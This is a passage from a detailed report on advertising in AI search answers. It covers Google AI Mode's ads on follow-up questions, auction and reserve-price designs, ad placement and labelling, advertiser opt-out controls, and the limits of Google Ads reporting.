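Han and Dai prove that an ad adds to the total only if vᵢ is at least f̂(q₀)/qᵢ, where f̂ is f rescaled to account for click-through rates. They use this amount as a reserve price, the lowest bid the auction will accept from that advertiser. The reserve rises when the ordinary answer is more relevant and falls when the ad is more relevant. With the relevance scores in the table and an f̂(q₀) of 0.40, the reserve would be $0.80 for the case seller and $4.00 for the phone seller. LERA's no-ad option produced the same minimum bids because both designs divide the value of showing no ad by the relevance of the ad. Unlike LERA, Han and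 Dai's design lets a company set that value according to how much it thinks the ordinary answer is worth.

In the version that places one item at a time, the system then chooses at random between the remaining ads and the ordinary content. It sets the odds to maximize total value minus a penalty for departing from the odds that relevance alone would give. A high bid can make an ad much more likely to appear when the penalty is light, but has little effect when it is heavy.

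The payment rule comes from the economist Roger Myerson's work on auctions. If x(b) is an ad's chance of selection with a bid of b, and r is its reserve price, the payment is

b · x(b) − ∫ᵣᵇ x(z) dz

The integral is a discount that keeps honest bidding in the advertiser's interest. Suppose the reserve is $0.80, the bid is $2.00, and the chance of selection rises steadily from 40% at the reserve to 60% at the bid. The bid multiplied by its 60% chance is $1.20. The discount is the average chance, 50%, multiplied by the $1.20 difference between the reserve and the bid, or $0.60. Subtracting the discount leaves $0.60, and dividing that by the 60% chance that the ad appears gives the advertiser a price of $1.00 per click.

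In experiments, Han and Dai's auctions earned more revenue per ad than an earlier design that did not screen ads in this way, and their answers stayed closer to the ones the model gave without ads. That closeness is partly a result of the auctions' objective, which penalizes departures from relevance. The experiments also measured quality by text similarity and did not ask users. The comparison is less relevant to Google because a separate sponsored unit does not change the wording of the answer. The idea that a better answer should make it harder for an ad to appear still applies.

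In Microsoft's system, the Opportunity Gate decides whether to show ads before the Orchestrator looks for any. If a turn passes, the Orchestrator selects exactly three ads, even if it found few good ones. Google, by contrast, shows ads in AI Overviews only when it detects commercial intent and has good, relevant ads available. When a follow-up answer has no ad, an outsider cannot tell whether Google detected no commercial intent, found no matching product, or rejected the bids it received.

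Microsoft tested AdsWorldEngine on Copilot users for 20 days. Ad coverage, a measure of how often ads appear, rose by 74%, and revenue per mille rose by 22%. Revenue per mille usually means revenue per thousand impressions, but companies also calculate it per thousand searches or page views. If the figure is per thousand ad impressions, each ad brought in more than before, and total revenue would have roughly doubled. If it is per thousand questions, each answer with ads brought in about 30% less than before.

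On either reading, a system with a gate trained to avoid unwanted ads showed more ads than the one it replaced. The extra ads may have been well chosen, but the published results of the live test include revenue and coverage, not what users thought.

### The foldable phone conversation, step by step

Schwartz's 6 November conversation shows what these steps might look like in AI Mode. The bottom row of the table records what Google displayed, and the rows above it are inferences from the questions, answers and ads.

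| Step | Which foldable phone to get | Whether the iPhone Duo needs a case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial relevance | Clear, because the person is choosing a product | Less clear from the question, but the answer lists cases with prices |
| Likely purchase | A foldable phone of any brand | A case for one model |
| Matching ads | Phones in sellers' product feeds | Cases in sellers' product feeds |
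| Auction | Phone sellers compete | Case sellers compete, perhaps with phone sellers |
| Ads shown | Three Samsung phones and one Motorola | Four cases, starting with one from Vyrloom |

The opening question would probably pass any reasonable check for commercial intent. The question about the case is less clear. A yes or no would have answered it, and an ad might have been a distraction by the standard that Microsoft's annotators applied to the concealer. But AI Mode recommended a case and named products, and Microsoft's gate is supposed to approve ads when the assistant has named concrete options. Google's pool example also supports showing an ad, because the answer there turned a request for advice into a reason to buy something.

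Google's systems also had to choose which purchase was most likely. The person had said they loved iPhones but not that they had bought one, so an ad for the iPhone Duo itself would also have made sense. The four cases suggest that the systems gave more weight to the subject of the latest question than to the unfinished decision about the phone. It is also possible that they considered phones but no phone seller won a place.

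Personal Intelligence cannot have influenced the choice of ad, because Schwartz was not signed in. But Google's *Privacy Policy* says that the company stores information about signed-out people under identifiers tied to their browser or device, and that this information can affect the ads they see.

The screenshot does not prove that Google used the earlier turn to choose the cases. Schwartz's message contained the words "iphones", "duo" and "case", so a system that ignored everything before it could have found the same products. A better test is to discuss a single phone and then ask "does it need a case?" If the ads were for cases that fit that phone, Google's systems must have identified it from the earlier conversation or from the new answer. A tester could distinguish between the two by asking a question whose answer does not repeat the phone's name.

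## Where the ads sit in the answer and how they are labelled

Ads in AI Mode usually sit below the answer, in a block headed "Sponsored". Both ads in Schwartz's November conversation appeared there. During 2026, people outside Google also found ads inside answers, in rows shared with unpaid products, and in panels that open when someone clicks a product. Google has announced some of these formats and confirmed one layout as an experiment, but screenshots are the only evidence for the rest.

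### Below the answer

When AI Mode ads first attracted wide notice in November 2025, they were at the bottom of the response, according to Engadget's *Google is testing ads in AI Mode* (2025). They were still there a year later. In the screenshot Rijo describes, the first answer ends with questions for the user, followed by a standard warning that AI can make mistakes and a row of feedback icons. The sponsored unit comes after these. Its four cards appear under the heading "You might consider these related products" and share one "Sponsored" label with a menu button beside it. The follow-up answer has its own unit, also with one label and four cards.

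The ads are fairly easy to tell apart from the answer because the warning and the icons mark where it ends. The heading makes this a little harder because it sounds like a suggestion from the assistant. Once the person asks another question, the ads are no longer at the end of the page. The phone ads stayed in the conversation between the first answer and the question about the case, so anyone scrolling back up to compare the phones would pass them again.

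Google told Schwartz that multiturn ads would be "clearly labeled as 'Sponsored.'" Both units had that label. The statement does not specify the label's size or whether each card needs one.

Text ads appear in the same position. Sachin Patel, a reporter at the trade site Search Engine Watch, published a screenshot of four text ads under one answer. Schwartz (2026) covered the screenshot in *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* on 4 November, writing that people would generally see one or two ads, sometimes three, but was not sure that four was new. Ordinary Search has officially shown up to four text ads since 2016.

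In *Google AI Mode gains a fourth ad slot below some answers*, Rijo (2026) describes the ads shown with an answer about AI SEO, the business of getting a brand mentioned in AI-written answers. A thin dividing line, the label "Sponsored" and a sentence beginning "To get started with AI SEO, you can explore services" appear above ads for eintelligenceweb, HubSpot, Yext and Siteimprove. Each ad is a card with a logo and the advertiser's name, but no web address. The box for typing a follow-up is directly under the fourth ad, and the answer's unpaid sources are in a panel at the side.

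On 12 November the search consultant Glenn Gabe posted another example, this time with products from local shops. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes an answer about FootJoy golf shoes that ends by asking about sizes, widths and spikes. A "Sponsored" block follows, with four pairs of shoes under a heading that offers "some options available from local retailers". The heading covers all four sellers, but only two of the cards show that the seller is local, with location pins for places in Bucks County, Pennsylvania.

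In ordinary Search, Google groups text ads under a "Sponsored results" label that stays visible as people scroll, and lets them collapse the ads. The published descriptions of AI Mode ads mention neither feature. A label that stays visible would be useful in a long conversation, where an answer and its ads can take up more than one screen.

### Ads in the product panel

In Gabe's golf shoe example, the answer's source cards linked to entries in Google's product database, the Shopping Graph, rather than to shops or publishers. Clicking a card opened a panel about the product with more ads, shown as paid listings under the heading "Sponsored Stores".

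Gabe had found the same kind of listing in March 2026, after searching for men's chinos from Gap. According to PPC Land (2026), the panel showed a sponsored Gap listing at $29.00 directly above an unpaid Gap listing for the same item at the same price. If a shopper clicked the ad, Gap would presumably pay for a visit it could have had for free.

These panels make it harder to count an answer's ads. A screenshot of the conversation alone would not show them, including the full-length panel from Schwartz's test.

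### Inside a list of recommendations

On 20 May 2026 Google announced a format called Highlighted Answers, which puts an ad inside a list of recommendations. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) gives the example of someone asking for the best language apps for a trip. AI Mode writes a list, and an ad that is "highly relevant" and "high-quality" can appear as one of the items. Google does not say whether the ad makes the list longer or replaces an unpaid recommendation.

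Five days later, the New York entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukenas posted what seems to be an example on LinkedIn. Kaziukenas had typed "I want to buy a new coffee maker" into AI Mode. The answer explained how to choose one, citing outlets such as Serious Eats, and then listed recommended models, with an ad in the middle of the list. According to PPC Land, the ad had a picture, name, price, star rating and seller like the unpaid items around it, differing only in its small "Sponsored" tag. MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) identifies the ad as a Highlighted Answer.

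Kaziukenas argued that ads in this position influence how people read the answer, even if payment has no effect on what the model writes. This is plausible for a list like this one, because a person who asks for recommendations expects each item to have been chosen because it is good, and the ad sits among those items. The phone ads in Schwartz's test came after the list, so they did not look like a sixth recommendation.

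Both Kaziukenas and PPC Land called the placement "mid-conversation", by which they meant the middle of a single answer. As far as the published account shows, that was the first answer in the conversation, not a later one.

### Inside the body of the answer

Brodie Clark found a carousel of ads inside an answer at the end of August. Schwartz (2026) published Clark's screenshots on 31 August in *Google AI Mode Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit*, and quoted Clark's comment that the carousel was "now showing inline within the response for the first time". Paid products had already appeared inside answers as single items in a list, as in the coffee maker search.

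One screenshot shows an answer about bed sheets. PPC Land (2026) gives the order of its parts:

1. An explanation of the difference between percale and sateen weaves.
2. A sponsored carousel of five sheet sets, with a line introducing them as options in sateen, percale and bamboo.
3. A section called "Community Experiences", with comments from Architectural Digest and a YouTube review channel.
4. Questions about whether the person sleeps hot, which texture they prefer and what they want to spend.

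The ads appear before the reviewers' comments and before AI Mode asks about a budget. All five advertised sets cost between $261 and $330, and three came from the same shop, The Company Store. Someone with $80 to spend would have to read past them to reach the question about price. Stating that budget in a follow-up could lead to more suitable ads, if Google's systems used it.

Clark's other screenshot shows an answer about headphones. The body of the answer includes one sponsored product, a pair of Beats headphones from Temu at $134.63, with four bullet points about noise cancellation, battery life and connections. Another sponsored block follows the answer's closing questions and shows Beats Studio Pro headphones from four sellers at $198.99 to $348.72. The cheaper Temu pair may not be the same product, since its Apple W1 chip and 22-hour battery life match the older Beats Studio3 Wireless.

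PPC Land found the accounts of this test inconsistent because Schwartz reported both the carousel and the single product inside the answer, while Clark mentioned a carousel inside it and another unit at the bottom. This is probably because Clark posted the two screenshots separately and the quoted words refer only to the bed sheets. Together, the screenshots show that a carousel can appear in the body of an answer or at the bottom. Google did not comment on what determines the position.

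In September, Patel found ads that looked even more like ordinary answers. They were sentences with text links, in the same style as the rest of AI Mode's writing, under the word "Sponsored". In *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*, Schwartz (2026) tried a similar search and got normal ads, separated from the answer and below it. Google may have been showing the new format to only some users, though the searches were not identical. Schwartz thought the text ads looked too much like unpaid content but doubted they would get as many clicks as the usual format, since people tend not to click links in AI answers.

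### Paid and unpaid products in one row

A carousel in AI Mode can contain both ads and unpaid products. In October, Google tested a new way of separating them, which Patel reported on the 28th. Rijo (2026) compares the new design with the earlier one in *Google AI Mode test groups shopping ads under one Sponsored heading*.

| | Earlier design | October test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label on ads | "Sponsored" on every paid card | One "Sponsored" heading for all the paid cards |
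| Label on unpaid products | None | "All products" |
| Example | Three paid sets of bed sheets, a thin vertical line, then one unpaid set | Three paid outdoor cushions, then one unpaid chair pad |

In the test, paid products came first, and their titles were in blue while unpaid titles were in black. Once the "Sponsored" tags moved off the individual cards, title color was the only sign on each card that it was an ad. This sign is not obvious because links are usually blue.

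The order also affected which prices a shopper saw first. The three sponsored outdoor cushions cost $90.49, $134.99 and $149.25. The product after them, a $10.00 IKEA chair pad, was the only unpaid item visible without scrolling. A chair pad is not a substitute for a bench cushion, so the price gap is not a fair measure of what the ads would cost a shopper.

Search Engine Watch called the test a clearer split than the earlier design, but Schwartz wrote in *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* (2026) that it was unclear even from the screenshots whether the "All products" items were ads. The wording is part of the problem, since "all" would normally include the sponsored ones. "Unpaid products" would be clearer. If a journalist who writes about Google's ads every week could not tell, some shoppers would probably struggle too.

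A Google spokesperson confirmed to Schwartz that the layout was one of its "ongoing experiments with ads in AI Mode" and said that all sponsored listings are labeled "Sponsored", which is consistent with both designs. The screenshots don't show whether people notice the labels.

### The other formats announced in May

Google has not specified where in the answer Conversational Discovery ads would appear. Gemini writes the text of these ads for each search, and Google announced them alongside Highlighted Answers. *Ads in AI Mode*, Google's page for advertisers, describes its new formats in general as "integrated directly into AI-generated responses", which suggests the ads would appear inside the answer rather than below it.

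Search Engine Land's *Google tests new conversational ad formats in AI Mode and Search* (2026) says Google is "rolling out" the new formats, but Google described both AI Mode formats as tests. Nobody appears to have published an ad they could identify as a Conversational Discovery ad. The headphones ad from August had similar model-written text, but Google never said which format it was.

Google also expanded Direct Offers, a pilot that had shown shoppers discounts since January. The brands taking part included Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal. Google said the offers would now appear in the AI Mode response itself as people explored their options. It also planned to let Gemini bundle products and promotions for a particular search, let shoppers buy from some sellers without leaving Google, and add travel deals from companies such as Booking and Expedia. In May, Google described these additions as "coming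 soon", and the format was still a pilot. Google has not said whether Direct Offers can appear on follow-up answers.

### Who writes the ad

A traditional text ad contains words that the advertiser wrote or approved. Ads in AI Mode can also contain what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", a short description of the product that Gemini writes from information it gathers. The explainer appears beside the advertiser's own material in both Highlighted Answers and Conversational Discovery ads.

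"Independent" here means independent of the advertiser. According to Rijo, advertisers cannot write, edit, approve or refuse the explainers. But Google runs the model that writes them and earns money if someone clicks the ad. Google says the explainer "ensures transparency and builds trust", but its announcement gives no evidence for this.

In the headphones ad, Temu presumably supplied the product name, picture and price through its feed, and the model wrote the four bullet points. A line under them stated that AI responses about ads are generated independently. A reader who skipped that line could easily take the bullet points for AI Mode's own assessment of the headphones, or for the seller's description.

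The copy under the ad in the coffee maker search also looked machine-written. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst at Sonata Insights, pointed this out in a LinkedIn comment quoted by MediaPost, and called the blending of unpaid and sponsored content "troubling". Gemini may therefore be writing both unpaid and paid recommendations, in the same tone. Readers can usually recognize advertising copy by how it sounds, and this format removes that clue.

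In a Conversational Discovery ad, Gemini also creates the advertiser's part of the ad for each search. The advertiser supplies the product and the source material. The same model may write both the sales message and the supposedly independent description beside it, so the boundary between them depends on how Google instructs the model and lays out the ad.

It is less clear who writes the sentences that introduce a sponsored block, such as the one offering golf shoes from local retailers. These sentences cover several competing advertisers, so a single advertiser probably didn't write them. Rijo notes that neither of the original reports on the four text ads identified the introductory sentence as an explainer.

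### Which formats have appeared on follow-up answers

The table gives the status of each format as of early December 2026. "Sighted" means someone outside Google had published an example but Google had not confirmed the format.

| Format or placement | First reported | Status | Confirmed example on a follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product cards below the answer | By November 2026 | Launched | Yes |
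| Direct Offers | January 2026 | Pilot | No |
| Sponsored stores in a product panel | March 2026 | Sighted | No |
| Highlighted Answers | May 2026 | In testing | No |
| Conversational Discovery ads | May 2026 | In testing | No |
| Carousel or single product inside the answer | August 2026 | Sighted | No |
| Text links inside a sponsored passage | September 2026 | Sighted | No |
| "Sponsored" and "All products" headings | October 2026 | In testing | No |
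| Four text ads below the answer | November 2026 | Sighted | No |
| Local retailer ads below the answer | November 2026 | Sighted | No |

Two more sightings are too uncertain to classify. In January, Gabe found an ad for guides and articles, which Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google AI Mode Ads* (2026) described as a possible new format. In October, the advertising specialist Anthony Higman posted an ad with what looked like sitelinks, which are extra links to specific pages on the advertiser's site. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads Sitelinks In AI Mode*, thought it looked "off".

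Most of the examples in the table seem to come from first answers, because the reports describe a single search and response. The golf shoe and AI SEO examples are harder to classify because the published accounts do not give the exact question. Schwartz did not describe the format of the ads on the deepest turns, so the product cards on turn 2 are the only clear example of a follow-up format.

The other formats may still appear on follow-ups. The Google help text that Schwartz quotes allows ads "directly within or alongside" AI answers and includes follow-up questions. Google could therefore put a carousel in the middle of a fourth answer without changing its published description.

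Each of the two turns in the November screenshot had one unit of four cards. At that rate, a person would see 16 paid cards under four "Sponsored" labels in a four-turn conversation. This is an extrapolation, because the screenshot shows only eight cards and nobody has published a count for the later turns. A real conversation could have fewer cards if some turns had no ads. It could also have more, since the headphones answer had five paid products and four answers like it would have 20.

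## What advertisers can and cannot switch off

Advertisers cannot take their ads out of AI Mode while keeping them in ordinary Google Search. *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) reports that eligible Search, Shopping and Performance Max campaigns enter AI Mode automatically in every country where it has ads, and that in the United States this includes the answers to follow-up questions.

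Advertisers cannot buy ads in AI Mode alone. *Google AI Mode ads* (Froggatt, 2026), a guide published by Adthena, says there is "no campaign type and no placement checkbox" for it, and no separate bidding. Similarly, according to Google's older help page, advertisers cannot target AI Overviews directly or opt out of them.

Automatic entry does not guarantee that an ad will appear, and most AI Mode queries seem to produce no ads. Adthena found ads on 5.8% of the US AI Mode queries it tracked in the second quarter of 2026, before Google launched ads on follow-ups.

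### Exact match is no longer a way out

Until autumn 2026, advertisers could indirectly keep their ads out of AI Mode. Exact match and phrase match keywords could not trigger ads there, so a Search campaign limited to those match types, with AI Max off, ran only in ordinary Search. Google has since changed the rule, which is why published accounts conflict.

| Date | Google's position on exact match |
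| --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Not eligible for ads in AI Overviews |
| September 2026 | Eligible in AI Mode as an experiment, when intent is "explicit and direct" |
| 28 October 2026 | Eligible in AI Mode and AI Overviews, when a search has direct commercial intent |

Some of the confusion dates from the first of these statements. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Exact Match Can Not Show Ads In AI Overviews* (2025) ends by describing exact match as "now eligible", which contradicts its headline, but the headline was correct at the time. The article quotes Ginny Marvin, who answers advertisers' questions publicly for Google, explaining that an exact match keyword was not eligible to compete, so it would not block a broad match version of the same keyword.

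Marvin called the September test a "small experiment", but Anthony Higman, who had spotted it, insisted that Google had changed the rules, according to PPC Land's *Exact and phrase match keywords gain AI Mode ads in Google test*. Google did change them less than eight weeks later, updating its help page on the day it announced multiturn ads. It linked to the page in the announcement but didn't mention the new rule. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews & AI Mode*, reported the change only on 4 December, after an advertiser pointed it out on X. Google confirmed to Schwartz that the change was live.

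Advertisers can now use narrow match types to keep an ad away from one kind of question in AI Mode, but not to keep it out of AI Mode entirely. According to the help page, exact and phrase match keywords "aren't eligible for contextual matching on broader exploratory questions," while "pool vacuum cleaners" is an example of a search with direct commercial intent. A seller with the exact match keyword "pool vacuum cleaners" can therefore appear when someone types those words into AI Mode, but the keyword should not trigger an ad when someone asks why their pool is green, even if the answer recommends vacuuming.

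Exact match keywords are also less narrow than their name suggests. Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce analyzed 383 million impressions from retailers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and found that only about 71% of exact match impressions were truly exact by July 2026, down from close to 100% a year earlier. PPC Land links much of the change to AI Max, so the share may be higher in campaigns that don't use it.

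### What the remaining controls cost

Pausing a campaign is the only certain way to keep its ads out of AI Mode, but it also stops them from appearing in ordinary Search. Most advertisers would lose more than they gained. For example, a shop that gets nearly all its customers from ads in ordinary Search would lose those customers to avoid a placement that may bring only a few clicks.

An advertiser gives up less by leaving out broad match and AI Max. This removes the ads that Google matches to exploratory questions, along with similar ads in ordinary Search. The advertiser has to leave out both, because broad match keywords qualify for AI Mode even without AI Max, as Marvin explained in Search Engine Land's *Ginny Marvin clarifies AI Max, AI Search ads*. Some advertisers may have AI Max without having asked for it, because in September 2026 Google began converting campaigns that used two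 older settings, automatically created assets and campaign-level broad match.

Whether an advertiser loses sales by switching off AI Max is disputed. Google's newer estimate, from April 2026, is that the full set of AI Max features brings an average of 7% more conversions than using just one of them, search term matching. This doesn't show what an advertiser would lose by switching them all off. In a four-month test by Xavier Mantica, a conversion through AI Max cost $100.37, against $43.97 through phrase match. That is only one test, but Smarter Ecommerce's study of 250 retail campaigns points the same way. An advertiser with similar results would save money by leaving AI Max off, but would give up access to newer formats such as Highlighted Answers, which Google reserves for AI Max and Performance Max.

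Switching AI Max off also disables its brand exclusions, according to Google's list of common questions. These exclusions are part of AI Max's brand controls and let an advertiser "prevent your ads from appearing alongside specific brands". Without them, a campaign that kept its broad match keywords could start showing ads on searches for brands the advertiser had blocked. Switching AI Max back on restores the old settings.

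Advertisers can also use negative keywords, which block an ad from searches containing particular words. These work in AI Max, but they also apply to ordinary Search, and they are much more literal than AI Max's matching. Michael Hulsmann of the firm SearchSavior points out that after an advertiser blocks one unwanted search, people can still search for the same thing in different words. The problem has been harder to fix since May 2026, because an advertiser who blocks a term from Google's search terms report may be blocking words that nobody used. The report can now show Google's interpretation of what a person wanted instead of what they typed.

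Shopping and Performance Max campaigns don't depend on match types, so narrowing keywords has no effect on them. A retailer can leave individual products out of the campaign, but this also removes them from its ads in ordinary Search.

Lowering bids has a similar drawback, because the same bid applies to ordinary Search and AI Mode. Suppose, as an invented example, that a shop makes $20 on each sale before advertising costs, and that 10% of people who click its ad in ordinary Search buy something, compared with 5% in AI Mode. A click is then worth $2.00 in ordinary Search and $1.00 in AI Mode. If the shop bids $2.00, it may pay almost twice what an AI Mode click is worth. If it bids $1.00, it loses the profitable ordinary clicks that would have cost between $1.00 and $2.00. If AI Mode clicks were worth more than ordinary ones, the shop could not raise its bid for them alone.

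### Controls over what the ad says

An advertiser that cannot choose the placement still has some influence over the ad's wording. A text ad in a Search campaign can have up to 15 short headlines, and Google picks two or three each time. Adthena collected 35,892 ads from AI Mode between 3 and 16 August 2026 and never found an advertiser with the same finished headline on two different prompts. The sample averaged about six ads per advertiser, so most had few chances to repeat a headline, but an advertiser with 976 ads did not repeat one either.

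Froggatt gives two of that advertiser's headlines. On a search for a travel credit card for everyday use, the ad read "2026's Best Travel Cards – 2026's Top Credit Cards". On a search for a card to use for travel, the second half became "The Best Travel Credit Cards". An advertiser who needs certain words to appear, perhaps for legal reasons, can normally pin a headline to a fixed position. AI Max ignores the pin if the advertiser has let it both customize text and choose the landing page.

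Google has also announced AI Brief, which will let advertisers give AI Max written instructions such as "never mention prices", name the kinds of searches they want to prioritize, and preview sample ads. Search Engine Land's description of AI Brief includes no way to opt out of AI Mode.

### Whether any control acts on follow-ups

Google has not announced any setting that blocks ads on follow-up answers but allows them on the first. The closest alternative is to exclude the United States, the only country where multiturn ads run, but an American retailer would have to give up its American customers to do so.

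The other controls may still affect opening questions and follow-ups differently. For example, a shop that sells only new laptops might have "refurbished" as a negative keyword. If someone asks AI Mode for refurbished laptops under $500, the keyword should block the shop's ad. If they then ask "which has the best battery?", they still want a refurbished laptop, but the follow-up doesn't contain the word. Google has not explained whether it checks negative keywords against only the follow-up or the whole conversation. If it checks only the follow-up, the ad could appear, and negative keywords will fail most often when earlier turns have made clearest what the person wants.

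Advertisers who want to avoid follow-ups can use only exact match keywords, but this is a rough filter. Follow-ups often leave out the product's name, so a campaign with only exact match keywords will probably appear on fewer of them than one with broad match. An exact match keyword could still match a follow-up with direct commercial intent, such as "Show me iPhone Duo cases".

### Categories that Google excludes

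Google's older help page lists adult content, alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare and politics as subjects on which Google does not show ads in AI Overviews. The list includes "and more", so it is incomplete, and advertisers cannot ask to be added to it.

The ads that Adthena found in AI Mode only partly fit this list. In the second quarter, it found no ads in law or banking in the US, and healthcare accounted for 0.38% of the ads. But the most visible advertisers in August included NerdWallet, LendingTree and Insurify, which compare financial products and insurance. Google may apply the finance exclusion more loosely in AI Mode than in AI Overviews, or it may not count comparison sites as finance.

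The healthcare exclusion has also loosened. In October 2026 Google began testing ads for certain pharmaceutical products, including prescription drugs, in both AI Mode and AI Overviews. The test covers only the United States, according to a statement to Adweek that Schwartz (2026) quotes in *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs*. Google told Schwartz that it had changed where drug ads could run, but not its policies on them. Schwartz looked for an example of these ads but found none.

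### Whether the missing switch matters

The case against Google's rule is that advertisers pay for a placement they did not choose and cannot test. A proper test would run the same campaign with and without AI Mode and compare sales. Because advertisers cannot switch AI Mode off, the closest substitute is to compare a broad match campaign with an exact match one. But those campaigns also reach different searches in ordinary Search, and since October both can appear in AI Mode.

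Google's pricing partly addresses this, because advertisers pay only for clicks and automated bidding can set a different bid for every auction. Google's *About keyword matching options* argues that bids "should reflect the unique contextual signals" of each search. In the shop example, automated bidding would learn to bid about $2.00 in ordinary Search and $1.00 in AI Mode, so the shop would not need a way to switch off its AI Mode ads.

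Automated bidding helps only if the system can distinguish the two placements or detect something else that predicts who will buy. Google has not published evidence on how well the system values a click from AI Mode, let alone one from a fourth turn. The system also needs accurate sales records, which a shop that sells mostly by telephone or in person may not have. It does not help advertisers who set their own bids.

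Some objections are unrelated to the price of a click. For example, a company may not want its ad beside a product description that Gemini wrote and the company cannot edit. An off switch would solve this problem, which a better bid does not address. The argument for the current rule is therefore fairly good for an online shop with automated bidding and reliable sales data, but weak for an advertiser that cares about where its name appears.

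### ChatGPT and Copilot

OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT separately from Google's campaigns, so a company advertises there only if it chooses to. A company can also compare its ChatGPT ad spending with the sales that followed more easily, because it doesn't have to separate out the results of ordinary search ads. It could not tell from that comparison alone which turn of a conversation produced a sale.

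Microsoft is closer to Google, since it sells ads in Copilot through the same business that sells ads on its Bing search engine, but it gives exact match keywords more weight. PPC Land reports that since December 2025 Microsoft has guaranteed them priority over every other campaign type competing for the same placement. When Google's AI Max and Performance Max could both serve an ad for a search, the ad with the higher Ad Rank runs. Microsoft's guarantee gives advertisers more control over which of their ads appears, but it doesn't let them keep their ads out of Copilot. When a company sells chatbot and search ads together, advertisers depend on its reports to tell the two apart.

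## What the reports show advertisers

When an ad runs in AI Mode, Google adds its impressions, clicks, cost and sales to the totals of the campaign it came from. As of early December 2026, advertisers could not separate those numbers from the campaign's results in ordinary Search or tell which turn of a conversation a click or sale came from. A separate line for AI Mode would still combine results from opening questions and follow-ups.

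### Which totals the ads join

Google Ads can report a campaign's performance separately for "top" ads, which usually appear above the unpaid results, and for all other ads. According to Google's older help page, ads in AI Overviews count as top ads. Ginny Marvin confirmed in a Q&A after Google's May 2026 marketing event that ads in AI Mode do too. Google groups these ads with other top-of-page ads and gives no separate breakdown, she said, according to Search Engine Land.

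The ads in Schwartz's test came after each answer, so "top" is an odd description of them. Marvin was speaking five months before Google launched multiturn ads, but if the rule also covers them, a phone case ad under a second answer counts as a top ad. An advertiser whose top ads start to get a lower click-through rate can't tell whether people have lost interest in the ads or whether more of the impressions now come at the bottom of long answers.

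Performance Max has its own report, which divides results by channel. The report can also split them by type of sale or other outcome, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads PMax Segmentation In Asset Reporting & Channel Reporting Features*. But PPC Land found no segment that isolates AI Mode in Search, Shopping or Performance Max campaigns.

Google's stated reason is that its reporting features are "always focused on what will be most actionable". Its help page also says that ads in AI Overviews are "still in early stages" and that Google is still considering what reporting should look like. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Help Doc On Ads In AI Overviews & Experiences* reproduces the same explanation from May 2025, and Marvin gave a similar answer a year later.

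The argument about actionable reports is partly circular. A separate line for AI Mode wouldn't help advertisers set a separate bid, but only because Google doesn't let them set one. They could still use the line to decide whether to keep broad match or move money to another company's ads. Small samples would be a better argument for Google. A shop with two AI Mode sales in a month would learn little from a separate line, and might abandon a good placement after a bad week. That would justify hiding the line until a campaign had enough clicks.

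In June, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced separate reports for website owners on how often their pages appear in features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode. A shop can therefore look up its unpaid impressions in Google's AI features, but not the impressions of its ads there.

### What remains of the conversation

The search terms report lists searches that triggered an advertiser's ads. Google's *About the search terms report* gives the example of a tulip seller whose ads appeared on searches for red roses and purple orchids because it used the broad match keyword "flowers". The seller discovers this in the report and switches to narrower keywords.

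For searches in AI Mode, AI Overviews, autocomplete and Google Lens (which searches with images), the report lists an interpretation of the search. Another Google help page calls this "the best approximation of the user's intent". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Max Inferred Intent vs Raw Text* reports that Marvin traced one puzzling match to an autocomplete suggestion in Maps and promised updates "to improve transparency".

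Schwartz's question about a case for the iPhone Duo might appear in the report as "iphone duo case". A case seller would learn what the person wanted, but not that the question was a follow-up or that the person was still choosing a phone. Google has not said whether the approximation covers only the latest question or the whole conversation.

A short phrase is easier to review than a long question and reveals less about the person who asked, but it is less useful to a company that has to check exactly which questions its ads appeared with. Search Engine Journal lists compliance reviews and finding negative keywords among the report's traditional uses.

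The longer questions people ask in AI Mode are hard to find in the reports. *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports* (Kerhoas, 2026) analyzed more than 400 Google Ads accounts and found no clear shift toward longer reported queries. Kerhoas treats this as evidence of gaps in the reporting, which fits with Google replacing long questions with short approximations. But the accounts may also have received too few of their clicks from AI Mode to change the overall pattern.

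The "approximation" rule also affects which part of an account records the click. Normally, if someone searches for "skydiving license" and the advertiser has that exact match keyword, Google prioritizes it over the advertiser's other keywords. Google does not treat an AI Mode search as technically identical to any keyword, so it may instead choose another ad group that its systems consider more relevant. An advertiser therefore can't rely on exact match keywords to collect its AI Mode clicks in one place.

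### New labels that identify something else

Google has added detailed reporting for AI Max, which is easy to confuse with AI Mode. Google's *About reporting in AI Max for Search campaigns* describes reports on search terms, keywords, landing pages and the text and images in ads. In September 2026 Google added another report, on the "Search Ads journey" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads New AI Max Reporting For Search Ads Journey*). Two months later, Rijo still found no reporting on individual turns of a conversation, although the new report's name might suggest that it covers them.

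In October, advertisers noticed four new columns in the Google Ads search terms report, showing how Google matched a search and where the landing page, headline and description came from. *Google Ads search terms report adds 4 source columns for AI Max* (Rijo, 2026) describes a car wash account with 353 clicks over 30 days. The search "car wash near me" appears in several rows, each with a different combination of headlines, and the top row has 12 clicks. The owner can see which headlines went with those clicks, but not whether any of the clicks came from AI Mode.

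A click code introduced in November has the same limitation. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's new parameter shows when an 'exact' click was really AI Max*, advertisers can add the code to the web address an ad links to, and Google fills in the value "a" when AI Max matched the ad to the search, even if the keyword is exact match. But AI Max also works in ordinary Search, and ads can appear in AI Mode without AI Max.

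A tag in the United Kingdom comes closer to what advertisers want because it marks clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode. But it stays in the address when someone shares the link, so anyone who opens the shared link can look like another visitor from Google's AI. In *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links*, Southern (2026) advises also checking which site the visitor came from. The tag can't measure multiturn ads because they run only in the United States.

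### Why an average can give the wrong bid

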